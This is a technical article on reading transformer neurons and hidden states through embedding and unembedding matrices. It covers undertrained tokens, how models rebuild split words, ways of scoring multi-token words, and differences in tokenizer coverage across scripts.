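The residual stream starts as the embedding row of the current token. By the last layer, it must have large dot products with the unembedding rows of likely next tokens. Early states are therefore closer to the embedding space and late states to the unembedding space.

The logit lens shows the difference between tied and untied models most clearly before the first layer. In a tied model, the current token's score is the dot product of its row with itself, which is usually large, so the lens tends to return the current token. In an untied model, the current token has no such advantage. Training instead encourages high scores for tokens that often come next, because a high score for "York" after "New" reduces the prediction error even when later layers add little.

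Tying doesn't make the intermediate layers easy to read. Lopardo and colleagues used a tuned lens, a fitted map covered in a later section, to predict the model's output from its initial state. The prediction was further from the final output in the tied OLMo-1B (9.2 bits) than in the untied one (7.0 bits), although later layers may compensate. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the most frequent tokens in the language dominated readings of the early layers.

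In an untied model, an analyst can combine a neuron's input weights and its value vector with either matrix:

| Weights | Matrix | What the top tokens mean |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights | Embedding | Tokens in the text that would activate the neuron if earlier layers left them unchanged |
| Input weights | Unembedding | Predictions already in the stream that would activate the neuron |
| Value vector | Embedding | Input tokens that the added direction resembles, as later layers may detect it |
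| Value vector | Unembedding | Tokens that the neuron promotes directly |

The embedding matrix is the natural choice for interpreting the input weights of early neurons, and the unembedding matrix is the natural choice for the value vectors of late neurons. Neither is clearly right in the middle of the model. Avrahamy and colleagues took this into account when they tested ROTATE on an early and a middle layer of Gemma, where the two matrices are tied, but only on middle-to-late layers of Llama, where they are untied.

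The additional tests on other layers provide some evidence about which matrix to use, because ROTATE applied the unembedding matrix to input weights throughout. In Gemma, faithfulness stayed between 43% and 47% from layer 2 to layer 24. In Llama, it was about 50% in layers 4 and 8, 71% in layer 18 and 58% in layer 22. This pattern would be expected if the unembedding matrix worked less well for interpreting the early layers of an untied model. However, the two models differ in other ways, and even the early Llama layers were well above the random baseline.

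### The argument of Dar and colleagues

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, argue that one matrix can interpret all of a transformer's weights. They worked mainly with GPT-2 medium, which is tied. Let M be the shared matrix with one row per token, h a state, k a neuron's input weights and v its value vector. For neurons, the argument has five premises:

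1. States are readable at every layer. M · h gives meaningful token scores even if h isn't the final state.

2. Additions to the stream are readable too. Since the model adds v to states, M · v is also meaningful.

3. A dot product between vectors can be rewritten as one between token scores. If M has full rank, some matrix N undoes it, so that N · M · h = h. The comparison k · h then equals (Nᵀk) · (Mh), where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. This is a sum over the vocabulary of each token's score in the state, multiplied by a weight for that token. If the scores are meaningful, the weights in Nᵀk should be as well.

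4. Normalization can be ignored, because it changes a vector's size and not its direction.

5. M can replace Nᵀ. The two give the same ranking if the columns of M are perpendicular and equally long, which is roughly true in GPT-2.

It follows that M · k interprets the input weights just as M · v interprets the value vector.

The team tested the fifth premise more directly than the others. For random pairs of vectors, they kept only the 1,000 largest entries of each projection and checked how well the dot product of the shortened lists matched the original dot product. The agreement was 0.83 with M and 0.10 with an exact inverse. M is therefore better for short lists, although in GPT-2 large the exact inverse did better at most list lengths, but its results were erratic.

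The third premise is purely algebraic and holds for any full-rank matrix, even a random one, so it can't show that a particular matrix gives meaningful token scores. Whether a matrix does so depends on the first premise.

In an untied model, the algebra still works with the unembedding matrix in place of M, but the first premise becomes doubtful for early layers. Dar and colleagues also give a more intuitive argument for projecting input weights, which is that comparing k with every token's embedding shows which tokens the neuron responds to. They note that the embedding and unembedding matrices are the same in GPT-2, but in an untied model this argument calls for the embedding matrix rather than the unembedding matrix used in the algebra.

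The paper's experiments support the projection, with one exception. The top-100 lists of a neuron's input and output weights overlapped more than those of random pairs, though only about 5% of neurons had an overlap of 15% or more. The team also fine-tuned a small GPT-2 to classify film reviews and projected the changes in its weights. The changes to the neurons' input weights often gave words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but the changes to the value vectors didn't. One might expect the opposite, since the value vectors have the more direct link to the output.

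### What changes the ranking

Suppose someone adds the same vector c to the unembedding row uₜ of every token t. The score of each token for a value vector v becomes:

(uₜ + c) · v = uₜ · v + c · v

The last term is the same for all tokens, so the ranking stays the same. The model's predictions don't change either, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) states this formally for output layers without a bias term. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, use the same fact to stabilize training. They subtract the average output row from every row after each training step, which keeps the logits small without affecting the probabilities.

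The rows of the unembedding matrix tend to share a large common component. Earlier work cited by Stollenwerk and colleagues attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm. Because of this shared component, the sign of a single token's score is a poor guide to whether that token gains or loses probability. For example, a token with a score of −1 gains probability if most other tokens score −3.

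The common component does matter when an analyst starts from a token and ranks neurons by how strongly they promote it, because c · v differs between neurons. Dar and colleagues searched this way for neurons related to a topic, starting from the average embedding of a few words, such as "cm", "kg" and "inches". Their results were more interpretable when they first subtracted the mean embedding.

The gain in the final normalization can reorder the tokens, as in the coffee-and-tea example, so the fourth premise of Dar and colleagues holds only for the division by the state's size. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which can reorder the tokens because it shifts each token's score by an amount that depends on the token's row. Dar and colleagues report that projecting weights without LayerNorm worked well in practice, but they applied LayerNorm to hidden states.

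Cosine similarity can also reorder the tokens, because it divides each score by the lengths of v and uₜ. The length of v is the same for every token, but the length of uₜ varies, so tokens with short rows move up. The example below uses v = (3, 1) and three tokens in an invented untied model. The last two columns show the effect of adding (0, 3) to every output row.

| Token | Input row | Score | Output row | Score | Cosine | New score | New cosine |
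|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | (2, 1) | 7 | (−1, 2) | −1 | −0.14 | 2 | 0.12 |
| York | (0, 2) | 2 | (3, −1) | 8 | 0.80 | 11 | 0.96 |
| Jersey | (−1, 2) | −1 | (1.5, 0.5) | 5 | 1.00 | 8 | 0.66 |

The top token for the same vector is "New" with the embedding matrix, "York" with the unembedding matrix, and "Jersey" with the unembedding matrix and cosine similarity. Adding (0, 3) to every row of the unembedding matrix raises all the output scores by 3, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged but changes the token with the highest cosine from "Jersey" to "York". Subtracting the mean row before computing cosines removes this dependence on the shift. For a neuron's direct effect on the output, the dot product with the gain included is the better measure, because the model computes its scores that way.

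### Row lengths and undertrained tokens

A token with an unusually long row tends to appear at the top or bottom of many lists. If the scores of 50,000 ordinary tokens follow a normal distribution, the highest is usually a little over 4 standard deviations above the mean. A token unrelated to the neuron but with a row three times as long would then come first about 8% of the time, instead of once in 50,000.

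A short row alone doesn't show that a token is rare, because very frequent tokens can have short rows too. In an early checkpoint of OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues found that output rows got longer with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then got shorter. *BPE Gets Picky* (2024) also found short embeddings among both the rarest and the most frequent tokens.

Developers often build the tokenizer and train the model on different text samples, so the vocabulary can include tokens that hardly occur in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) calls these undertrained tokens. They are also called glitch tokens because they can cause strange outputs when they appear in a prompt. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which is undertrained in several models that reuse GPT-2's tokenizer.

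Undertraining affects the two matrices differently. Every training step updates all rows of the unembedding matrix, including those of tokens that are never the correct next token. These tokens receive nearly the same updates, so their rows end up pointing in a similar direction, which lets the model give them all very low logits. In an untied model, a token's row in the embedding matrix gets a gradient only when the token occurs in the text. If the token never occurs, its row stays at its small initial value or shrinks towards zero through weight decay.

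Land and Bartolo used these patterns to find undertrained tokens. In untied models, they looked for input embedding rows with small norms. In tied models, they looked for rows close in direction to those of known unused tokens. They then prompted the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens and counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1%. They typically confirmed 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary, with 49 tokens confirmed in GPT-2 Medium, 556 in Llama 3 8B and 3,161 in Gemma 2B.

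Undertrained tokens can distort a projection in several ways:

- If a value vector points slightly along the direction that undertrained output rows share, hundreds of these tokens can rise together and fill the top of the list. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, found an extreme case in MiniCPM5-2B, where 478 reserved tokens have exactly the same output row and so always get the same score.

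- A row close to zero can also stand out. If the common component gives ordinary tokens scores around −5, a token with an almost empty row scores about 0 and may come first.

- Cosine similarity makes short rows more of a problem, since dividing by a tiny length turns leftover noise into a full-sized score. In Qwen3.8-27B, Zhang and colleagues measured a length of about 0.23 for input rows that had received no training, compared with a median of 0.93 for ordinary tokens.

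Masking these tokens before ranking, as Avrahamy and colleagues do in ROTATE, removes the distortion if the list of undertrained tokens is complete.

### What the output matrix itself encodes

Even well-trained rows have a structure of their own, which can affect any token list made from them. Miyashita (2026) studied this structure in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* using singular value decomposition, which splits the output matrix into directions. Each direction has a strength, called its singular value, and a score for every token. If the final state moves along a direction, each token's logit changes in proportion to its score times the singular value.

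Miyashita listed the top twenty tokens for each of the thirty strongest directions in three models and measured the average cosine similarity between the tokens' rows. A high average means the tokens cluster tightly.

| Model | First singular value divided by the second | Tightest cluster reported | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.90 | Punctuation and words such as "the" | 0.30 |
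| Gemma-2-2B | 3.82 | English spellings with the long s (ſ), used before the nineteenth century | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.92 | Korean characters | 0.66 |

Other directions in GPT-OSS-120B grouped simplified and traditional Chinese characters, software terms, and category nouns such as "Colours" and "Batteries". Tokens can therefore cluster by script, spelling or grammatical role as well as by meaning. If a value vector points partly along Qwen's Korean direction, Korean tokens may fill its list even if the neuron is unrelated to Korean text.

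The method is limited because its code doesn't subtract the mean row, so the large first singular values may partly reflect the component shared by all rows, which doesn't affect rankings. The code also leaves out the gain and shows only one end of each direction, although which end counts as the top is arbitrary.

Miyashita infers from the clusters that Gemma was trained on many historical documents and Qwen on a large amount of Korean. Land and Bartolo's findings suggest another explanation. They found many undertrained tokens containing the long s in an earlier Gemma model, and Korean characters that never appear in normal text among the tokens added to Qwen's vocabulary. Since the output rows of undertrained tokens point in similar directions, these clusters might be tight because the tokens were rare in training. Neither paper tests this explanation, which would reverse Miyashita's conclusion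 about the training data.

### Whether rare scripts are more exposed

Undertrained tokens are likely to be more common in rare scripts. A script may be common enough in the tokenizer's sample to get its own tokens but too rare in the training data for the model to learn them well. Byte-pair encoding also keeps the intermediate tokens it creates while merging. In scripts that use several bytes per character, these tokens can be partial characters, which seldom occur alone.

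The direct evidence is suggestive but limited. Miyashita gave each token a score that effectively measures the length of its row. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average score was 29.2, but a large group of tokens had nearly identical scores of about 3.0, the minimum. This group included Arabic diacritics, Hebrew sequences, isolated Chinese characters and the Thai words for "that", "have" and "all". In Gemma-2-2B, however, the lowest scores were mostly for single unaccented Latin characters and control characters, so the pattern may depend on the model.

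The undertrained tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed include a Hindi string in Gemma, a Cyrillic one in Llama 3 and a character of the Limbu script in Mistral. But they picked their examples by hand, partly for being striking, and many of the others are fragments of English or computer code. They also left incomplete characters out of the confirmation step, which may understate the problem in the scripts where it would be worst. Neither study reports the share of undertrained tokens for each script, so it is unclear whether rare scripts are more affected overall.

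Giving a script a larger vocabulary doesn't necessarily help. *MUTANT* (2025) trained two versions of LLaMA-3.2-1B with Indian-language tokenizers that shared the first 90% of their vocabularies. It found far more suspected glitch tokens when ordinary byte-pair encoding filled the last 10% than when tokens spanning several words did.

Scripts with almost no tokens of their own are less prone to this problem, because the tokenizer spells them out in byte tokens that many scripts share. In all four models that Zhang and colleagues examined, the only byte tokens whose rows showed no sign of training were the 13 that can't occur in valid UTF-8. The rows of the other byte tokens had about the same norm as those of frequent tokens. A list of byte tokens may therefore be hard to interpret even when the model has learned all of them well.

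## Words that the tokenizer splits

A word that the tokenizer splits has no row of its own in the unembedding matrix. At best, one of its pieces appears on the list, and that piece may be unrelated to the word's meaning. For example, the tokenizer of Llama-2-7B splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*). The split also depends on capitalization. "Hawaii" becomes "Hawai" and "i", but "hawaii" becomes "ha", "w", "ai" and "i".

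### Shared first pieces

A model writes a split word one token at a time. A prefix collision occurs when the word's first token also begins other words. For example, Feucht and colleagues describe a tokenization that splits "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling". Suppose the tokenizer also splits "patronizing" into "pat", "ron" and "izing". Neuron A, with the value vector (3, 0), helps the model write "patrolling", and neuron B, with the value vector (0, 3), helps it write "patronizing".

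| Token | Unembedding vector | Score for neuron A | Score for neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| guard | (2, 0) | 6 | 0 |
| pat | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| insult | (0, 2) | 0 | 6 |

"Pat" ranks second on both lists, with the same score. A reader can tell the neurons apart only because "guard" and "insult" are single tokens. In a language where the tokenizer splits most related words, the other entries would be fragments too.

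The later pieces of a word can be just as misleading. Feucht and colleagues describe neurons, which Elhage and colleagues found in 2022, that seem to convert the model's internal representations back into tokens. One of these neurons might respond to "st" and promote "rag", so that the model writes "straggler". An analyst who saw "rag" at the top of the neuron's list would probably think of cloth.

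Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, measured how well a first piece identifies the whole word. They took 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models and split each one in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". Using token directions from the Jacobian lens, a corrected readout covered in a later section, they found which of the 500 words had the direction closest to that of the first piece. This was the correct word in 29.0% to 58.2% of cases, depending on the model. Averaging the directions of both pieces gave 23.4% to 66.8%. Accuracy would probably be lower with a full vocabulary, which has far more than 500 candidates. Averaging also ignores the order of the pieces, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector.

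### How models rebuild split words

The matrix has no row for a word that the tokenizer splits, but the model may still represent the whole word. There is good evidence that models combine the pieces of a word into one representation at the position of its last token. Researchers call this detokenization, a term from Elhage and colleagues.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) first tested whether a model distinguishes words from nonwords in *From Tokens to Words*. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens from a collection of books and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping typical endings last. They then used a simple classifier to separate the two groups based on Llama-2-7B's states at the last token. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first layers and peaked at 89% in layer 13. At the second-to-last token it reached only 61%, so the difference depends mostly on the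 word being complete. The classifier's mistakes included classifying the rare word "Unitarianism" as a nonword and the invented "nonwith" as a word.

The team then tried to recover specific words. They took single-token words from Wikipedia text and split them artificially, for example splitting "cats" into "ca" and "ts". If the model rebuilds the word, the state at "ts" should resemble the row for "cats" in the input embedding matrix. They chose this matrix because the unembedding matrix would mainly show predictions of the next token. In a second test, they split the words by adding typos.

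Words that the tokenizer always splits have no row in either matrix, so this method can't recover them. For these words, the team applied Patchscopes to the state of the last token, using a prompt to repeat a word twice.

| Words | Readout | Best layers | At least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token words, artificially split | Input embeddings | Over 80% (layer 15) | 93.2% |
| Single-token words with a typo | Input embeddings | About 40% (around layer 15) | 66% |
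| Words that are always split | Patchscopes | 64% (layers 5 to 7) | 77.4% |

The high success rate for artificial splits shows that the model can rebuild a split word, but projection can read the word out only because it has its own row in the vocabulary matrix. "Northeastern" has no such row, so a state that represents it equally clearly would have to match some other token. The result therefore doesn't show that projection works for split words in general. The percentages in the last row of the table are also hard to compare with the others, because finding the nearest vocabulary row is a different task from writing out a word of several tokens.

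Patchscopes never recovered 22.6% of the words that are always split. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model's inner lexicon, its set of known words, may not include them. Alternatively, the model's states may have represented the words, but Patchscopes failed to extract them.

### What the MLP layers contribute

Detokenization matters for reading neurons because MLP layers seem to take part in it. Kaplan and colleagues report in their introduction that an MLP update promoted the full word in 85% of the words they evaluated. In their section on the experiment, however, they report 70%, for single-token words with typos. The 85% in that section is the share of another set of split words that they could recover from the residual stream. All of these words have a single-token form, so the result doesn't show how often MLP layers promote words that the tokenizer always splits.

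The other set contained words such as "eating", which the team split into "eat" and "ing". Removing the MLP updates that matched the full word, about 5% of the total, reduced the recovery rate from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random updates had little effect. The test is partly circular, because the team selected updates that resembled a certain row and then measured how much the state resembled that row.

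A test with country names avoids this problem because it measures the model's answers. Llama-2-7B named the correct capital for 95% of countries when their names were whole and for 88% when they were split. Removing random MLP updates lowered accuracy on split names to 74%, and removing the updates that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%. The matching updates therefore seem to help the model understand a split name. However, each update is the output of a whole layer, with thousands of neurons. Kaplan and colleagues expect a word's representation to combine several vectors, so there may be no single neuron for a given word.

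In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching to separate the roles of attention and the MLP. They ran single-token English words through Llama-2-7B both whole and split, and measured the cosine between the two states near the end of the model. Some splits worked much better than others. Splitting "poor" into "po" and "or" gave a cosine of 0.91, while splitting "error" into "err" and "or" gave 0.48.

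Since these two splits have the same last piece, the difference must come from what attention brings from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter patched the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, because they count from zero) from the successful run into the failed one. Across 6,409 such pairs, this moved the failed run 53% of the way towards the successful run's word. For pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food", patching attention moved the failed run only 1% of the way, while patching the output of the layer-1 MLP moved it 53%. Attention therefore carries information from the earlier pieces to the last position, where the MLP combines it with the last piece. They found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families.

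The two papers disagree about what the MLP does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving words from a stored lexicon. Busigin and Pinter scaled the output of the layer-1 MLP from zero to its normal size and found that the cosine rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They conclude that the MLP doesn't look up discrete entries. The smooth rise is weak evidence for this, because scaling up any added vector changes a state gradually, even if the MLP had looked that vector up. The disagreement matters when searching for word neurons, because if early MLP layers assemble words from their pieces, there may be no neuron for "northeastern", and no improvement to the output matrix would reveal one.

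*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found that models also rebuild words from single characters, and that the rebuilt representations matter for later reasoning. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) shows that some aspects of this process can be seen in a model's weights without running the model on any text.

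### Token erasure

Feucht and colleagues found another sign that models treat some token sequences as units. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the current token and its neighbours from a hidden state in Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B. At the last token of multi-token words and of names such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers, which did not happen at most other tokens. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure and suspect that a representation of the whole word or name overwrites the pieces. If so, projecting the state at the last token of a split word onto the vocabulary may not return even that token.

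To find the sequences that a model treats as units, the team defined an erasure score for a sequence of n tokens:

ψ = (δ(last, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)) / (1 + 2n)

δ(t, i) is the drop from layer 1 to layer 9 in the probability that a probe at position t assigns to the correct token i places away. The first term measures how much information the last token's state loses about that token. The sum covers the tokens one and two places before each position t in the sequence. Each of its terms is added if the earlier token belongs to the sequence and subtracted if it comes before the sequence.

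The tokenizer splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary". Suppose the probes' drop is 0.8 for tokens within the word and 0.1 for tokens before it. The whole word then scores (0.8 + 3 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.1) / 7, or about 0.41. The fragment "gary" scores about −0.02, because the drop is also 0.8 for "Cal", which is outside the fragment. The score is therefore higher for complete words than for their parts.

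The method produced about 1,800 sequences from 500 Wikipedia articles for Llama-2-7B, and 44.9% of them were multi-token words or names. For Llama-3-8B it produced about 900, and only 5% were multi-token words or names. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary four times as large, and its sequences were more often longer expressions such as "gold medalists". The method found only 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles for Llama-2-7B and 0.1% for Llama-3-8B, so a low erasure score is not evidence that a model lacks a word. The experiments cover only English text and two models of the same family.

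### Scoring a word from its pieces

An analyst can measure how strongly a state predicts a particular word by combining the probabilities of the word's pieces. There are several ways to combine them, and they can give different results. The example below uses invented probabilities for the text after "The guards were".

| Word | Probabilities of its pieces | First piece | Product | Geometric mean |
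|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| patrolling | 0.12, 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| patronizing | 0.12, 0.25, 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.024 | 0.29 |

**First-token scoring** scores each word by the probability of its first token alone. "Patrolling" and "patronizing" tie for first place, although "sleeping" is the most likely of the three words. The two words collide because they share the prefix token "pat", and the probability of "pat" includes every word that starts with it.

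Models can usually guess the rest of a split word from its first piece and the surrounding text. Gong, Huang and Wang gave models the correct first token of a concept together with the original text, and the models completed the concept correctly in 89.9% of cases. Because the text contained clues to the concept, this result does not show that the state contains the rest of the word.

**Summing** adds up the probabilities of several tokens that could express the same concept. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) sums lens probabilities over synonyms in 13 languages. An analyst can also include prefixes of the word, such as "t" and "te" for "tea". Summing captures probability that the model divides among tokens, but each additional token can cause false matches. For example, "t" is the start of thousands of words. Concepts with more synonyms or prefixes also have more chances to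 match. The Aya-23 paper applies a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches, but this may also remove real but weak signals.

**Multiplying along the sequence** uses all the pieces. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, apply the logit lens at each piece of an answer, with the earlier pieces included in the input. For a word with pieces x₁ to xₙ and a question q, the probability at a given layer is:

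p(word | q) = p(x₁ | q) × p(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This method removes most of the prefix collision because later pieces such as "rolling" and "ron" also count. However, it puts the earlier pieces of the word in the model's input. Once the input contains "n", "ort" and "he", the model may easily predict "astern" even if the state before the word had nothing to do with directions. The method also needs a text in which to place the pieces, so it can't score a value vector on its own.

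The product of the pieces' probabilities tends to be smaller for words with more pieces, which puts languages with longer splits at a disadvantage. Lim and colleagues therefore normalize by length. The geometric mean is a common way to do this, but it can overcorrect. In the example, it ranks "patronizing" first because the word's last piece is easy to predict from the others, even though the whole word has the lowest probability.

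Even the product of token probabilities can be wrong for a word that is also a prefix of other words. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) explains that converting token probabilities into word probabilities is more complicated than it looks. The 0.12 for "pat" includes the probabilities of "patrolling" and "patronizing". For the model to write the word "pat", the next token also has to end the word or start a new one. After "pat", the tokens "rolling" and "ron" together have a 75% chance of coming next, so the probability of the word "pat" is at most 0.03.

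### Reading out whole words

Patchscopes avoids having to score pieces because the model generates the whole word. Its main error is that the model's biases can override the inserted vector. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took the state of "broccoli" from a text describing it as purple and inserted it into a question about whether its colour was green or purple. The model still answered "green". Across four models, Patchscopes gave the colour from the text 18.84% less often on average when the model was strongly biased towards a different one.

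To reduce the error, the team ran the same question with the ordinary word in place of the vector, which shows what the model predicts without the context. Subtracting a multiple of the logits from this run from the Patchscopes logits improved the results by up to 33% in relative terms. The experiments covered attributes such as colour and gender. A model might similarly replace a rare split word with a more common one, but the team didn't test this.

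Patchscopes can also miss a word that the model represents. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) found that Patchscopes recovered fewer words from Qwen3.5-4B than the trend across model sizes would suggest. For nearly half of the Gujarati words inspected, the model at some layer wrote reasoning text or instructions that were not in the prompt. The 2B model never did this in the sample. The paper offers this behavior only as a hypothesis for the low recovery, but it is a reason not to read a failed Patchscopes test as proof that a model doesn't know a word.

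Gong, Huang and Wang propose Concept Lens, which separates finding candidates from scoring them. The model first completes highly ranked tokens into phrases, such as "black" into "black hole". Concept Lens then places each phrase in a fixed, neutral text and derives a vector for it from the states after the phrase. It ranks the phrases and the ordinary tokens together by how well their vectors match the original state.

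The team tested this on 2,400 texts that only hint at a concept that spans several tokens. With the Jacobian lens, the concept reached the top ten for 36.6% of the texts on average. Adding the correct concept to the candidates raised the figure to between 80.2% and 98.8%, depending on the model. Most failures therefore happened because the model never proposed the right phrase. The proposals also draw on the original text, so a list of candidates isn't independent evidence of what the state contains.

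### Adding rows to the matrices

One solution to a missing row is to add it. Kaplan and colleagues did this for words that Patchscopes could recover from Llama-2-7B. They took the state from the earliest layer where the recovery succeeded and converted it into a row for each matrix. To convert it, they fitted orthogonal maps, which preserve lengths and angles, on the model's existing tokens. They then adjusted only the new rows in a short training run.

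The new rows worked better than averages of the pieces' rows. On English Wikipedia, when the correct token was a new one, the model's top prediction was right 17.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for averages. Accuracy across all words was 51.9%, nearly the same as the original model's 52.2%.

Only words that Patchscopes recovered receive a new row, so any words it missed are still absent from every list. The new row also competes with the row for the word's old first piece. Accuracy for the new English words rises from 17.1% to 28.4% when either one counts as correct, so the model often still predicted the old piece. Mehta and colleagues found the same problem in generated text, where models achieved less than half of the possible reduction in tokens for most of the languages tested. A list from the expanded matrix may therefore rank the fragment above the word.

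New entries take priority over the original tokens in many tokenizers, so they can make other splits worse. Mehta and colleagues describe a tokenizer that splits "development" into "deve", "lop" and "ment". Adding "elop" would change this to "de", "v", "elop" and "ment".

### Languages other than English

Most of the evidence on detokenization comes from English words, and it may not apply to languages like Arabic, which packs a lot of grammar into single words. When Kaplan and colleagues looked for words to add to Llama-2-7B's vocabulary, Patchscopes recovered 72.9% of the split words from English Wikipedia and 58.3% from biomedical abstracts, but only 16.0% from Arabic Wikipedia. Rare words are unlikely to explain the gap, because the Arabic words had to occur at least fifty times in the test text and the English Wikipedia words only once.

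Kaplan and colleagues suggest that many Arabic words are missing from Llama-2-7B's inner lexicon. That may be because the model learned mostly from English text, not because of the structure of Arabic. The test is also harder if the tokenizer splits an Arabic word into more pieces, because the model has to reproduce all of them. For the Arabic words that Patchscopes recovered, the new rows worked well, and the model correctly predicted the new token in 40.2% of cases.

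Mehta and colleagues applied the method to fourteen languages, including Hungarian, Serbian, Hindi, Gujarati and Burmese, mainly with the model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They found that models often build a word from left to right. For example, the tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". Patchscopes recovered "Lay" at the second piece in the first layer, and the full name at the last piece in the fifth layer. The same pattern appeared in several languages, including English and Gujarati. A state can therefore represent a part of a word that, like the whole word, has no row of its own.

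Mehta and colleagues tried several ways of creating new rows and tested the expanded models on topic classification and reading comprehension. Averaging the rows of the pieces worked best in languages with Latin script. In most languages with other scripts, rows made from recovered states did better, by about 20 percentage points in several cases. This may be because the pieces carry less meaning in those scripts, where some are only byte tokens, but the evidence is indirect. Rows from recovered states did poorly in languages that the model doesn't officially support, such as Amharic.

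Splitting words at grammatical boundaries, a possible approach for languages with many endings, doesn't necessarily help. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments, Llama-2-7B handled "advanced" well when it was split into "ad" and "vanced", but poorly when it was split at the grammatical boundary into "advance" and "d". In the second case, it predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of a new word. This is a single English example, and the study excludes words that are always split.

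It is unclear how much a language's word structure matters on its own. Mehta and colleagues grouped their languages by script and amount of available data. Hungarian, which builds long words from many endings, was in the same group as Vietnamese, which hardly uses endings. Amharic, Gujarati, Odia and Burmese differ from that group in both script and available data, so comparing the groups can't isolate the effect of word structure.

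## Scripts with few tokens of their own

Tokenizers vary widely in how many recognizable tokens they have for each script, and a large vocabulary doesn't guarantee good coverage of every one.

### Tokens per script

In *LangMAP*, Meister, Salhan and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens written entirely in one script. The numbers in brackets are the counts of tokens longer than one character. The English column includes only tokens made of unaccented Latin letters and leaves out single letters.

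| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | English | Devanagari | Arabic | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 262,144 | 139,481 | 13,684 (13,519) | 8,408 (8,008) | 3,850 (3,769) |
| Llama 3 | 128,256 | 71,150 | 958 (845) | 3,729 (3,594) | 3 (0) |
| Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 | 151,936 | 68,871 | 67 (1) | 4,008 (3,449) | 28 (0) |

Qwen 3 has a larger vocabulary than Llama 3 but only one Devanagari token longer than a character. If a Qwen 3 neuron promoted the Hindi word for tea, the neuron's list of top tokens could show little more than one of the word's letters. The same is true of Tamil in both models.

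Coverage also varies between scripts within a model. *NusaAksara* (2025), a benchmark for Indonesian scripts, counts 97,272 Latin, 6,515 Cyrillic, 2,289 Korean, 1,392 Greek and 1,346 Thai tokens in Llama 3.1, but only 22 Hebrew and 2 Bengali. Sailor-7B, which is based on Qwen 1.5, has 3,183 Hebrew tokens and 56 Devanagari. An analyst would therefore have a better chance of reading Hebrew in the Qwen family and Hindi in Llama 3.

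*Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) compares public tokenizers with 100,000 to 248,000 entries. Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, compared seven tokenizers on 100 languages and concluded that how developers divide a vocabulary among languages matters more than its size. Gemma 3's tokenizer used an average of 5.3% of its vocabulary on a two-megabyte sample of a single language. Most of the tokens that could appear on a neuron's list are therefore not used in any given language.

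A tokenizer can also have a token in its vocabulary but not use it where a reader would expect. Meister and colleagues give the example of the German word "Rathaus" (city hall), which consists of "Rat" and "haus". A tokenizer trained mostly on English merges "t" and "h" early, so it can't split the word between them even if it has tokens for both parts.

### Tokens per word

The average number of tokens per word indicates how often words have their own row. On Ukrainian court documents, *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) measured 2.43 tokens per word for Llama 4, 2.65 for Llama 3.3 and about 3.90 for Qwen 3. Gubler reports 1.3 for English, 1.5 for French and 1.7 for German with OpenAI's gpt-oss tokenizer. Czech and Polish needed between 2.2 and 3.7 tokens per word, even though they use Latin script.

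*The African Language Tax* (2026) measured tokens per word on translations of the same sentences. The table shows each tokenizer's results relative to English, which is set to 1.

| Language | Script | GPT-5 | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | Latin | 1.35 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Yoruba | Latin | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 7.36 | 3.05 | 2.47 |
| Manding languages | N'Ko | 8.92 | 8.86 | 8.73 |

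GPT-5's tokenizer splits an Amharic word into almost nine tokens on average. Gemma 4's uses far fewer, relative to English, but none of the three tokenizers handles N'Ko well.

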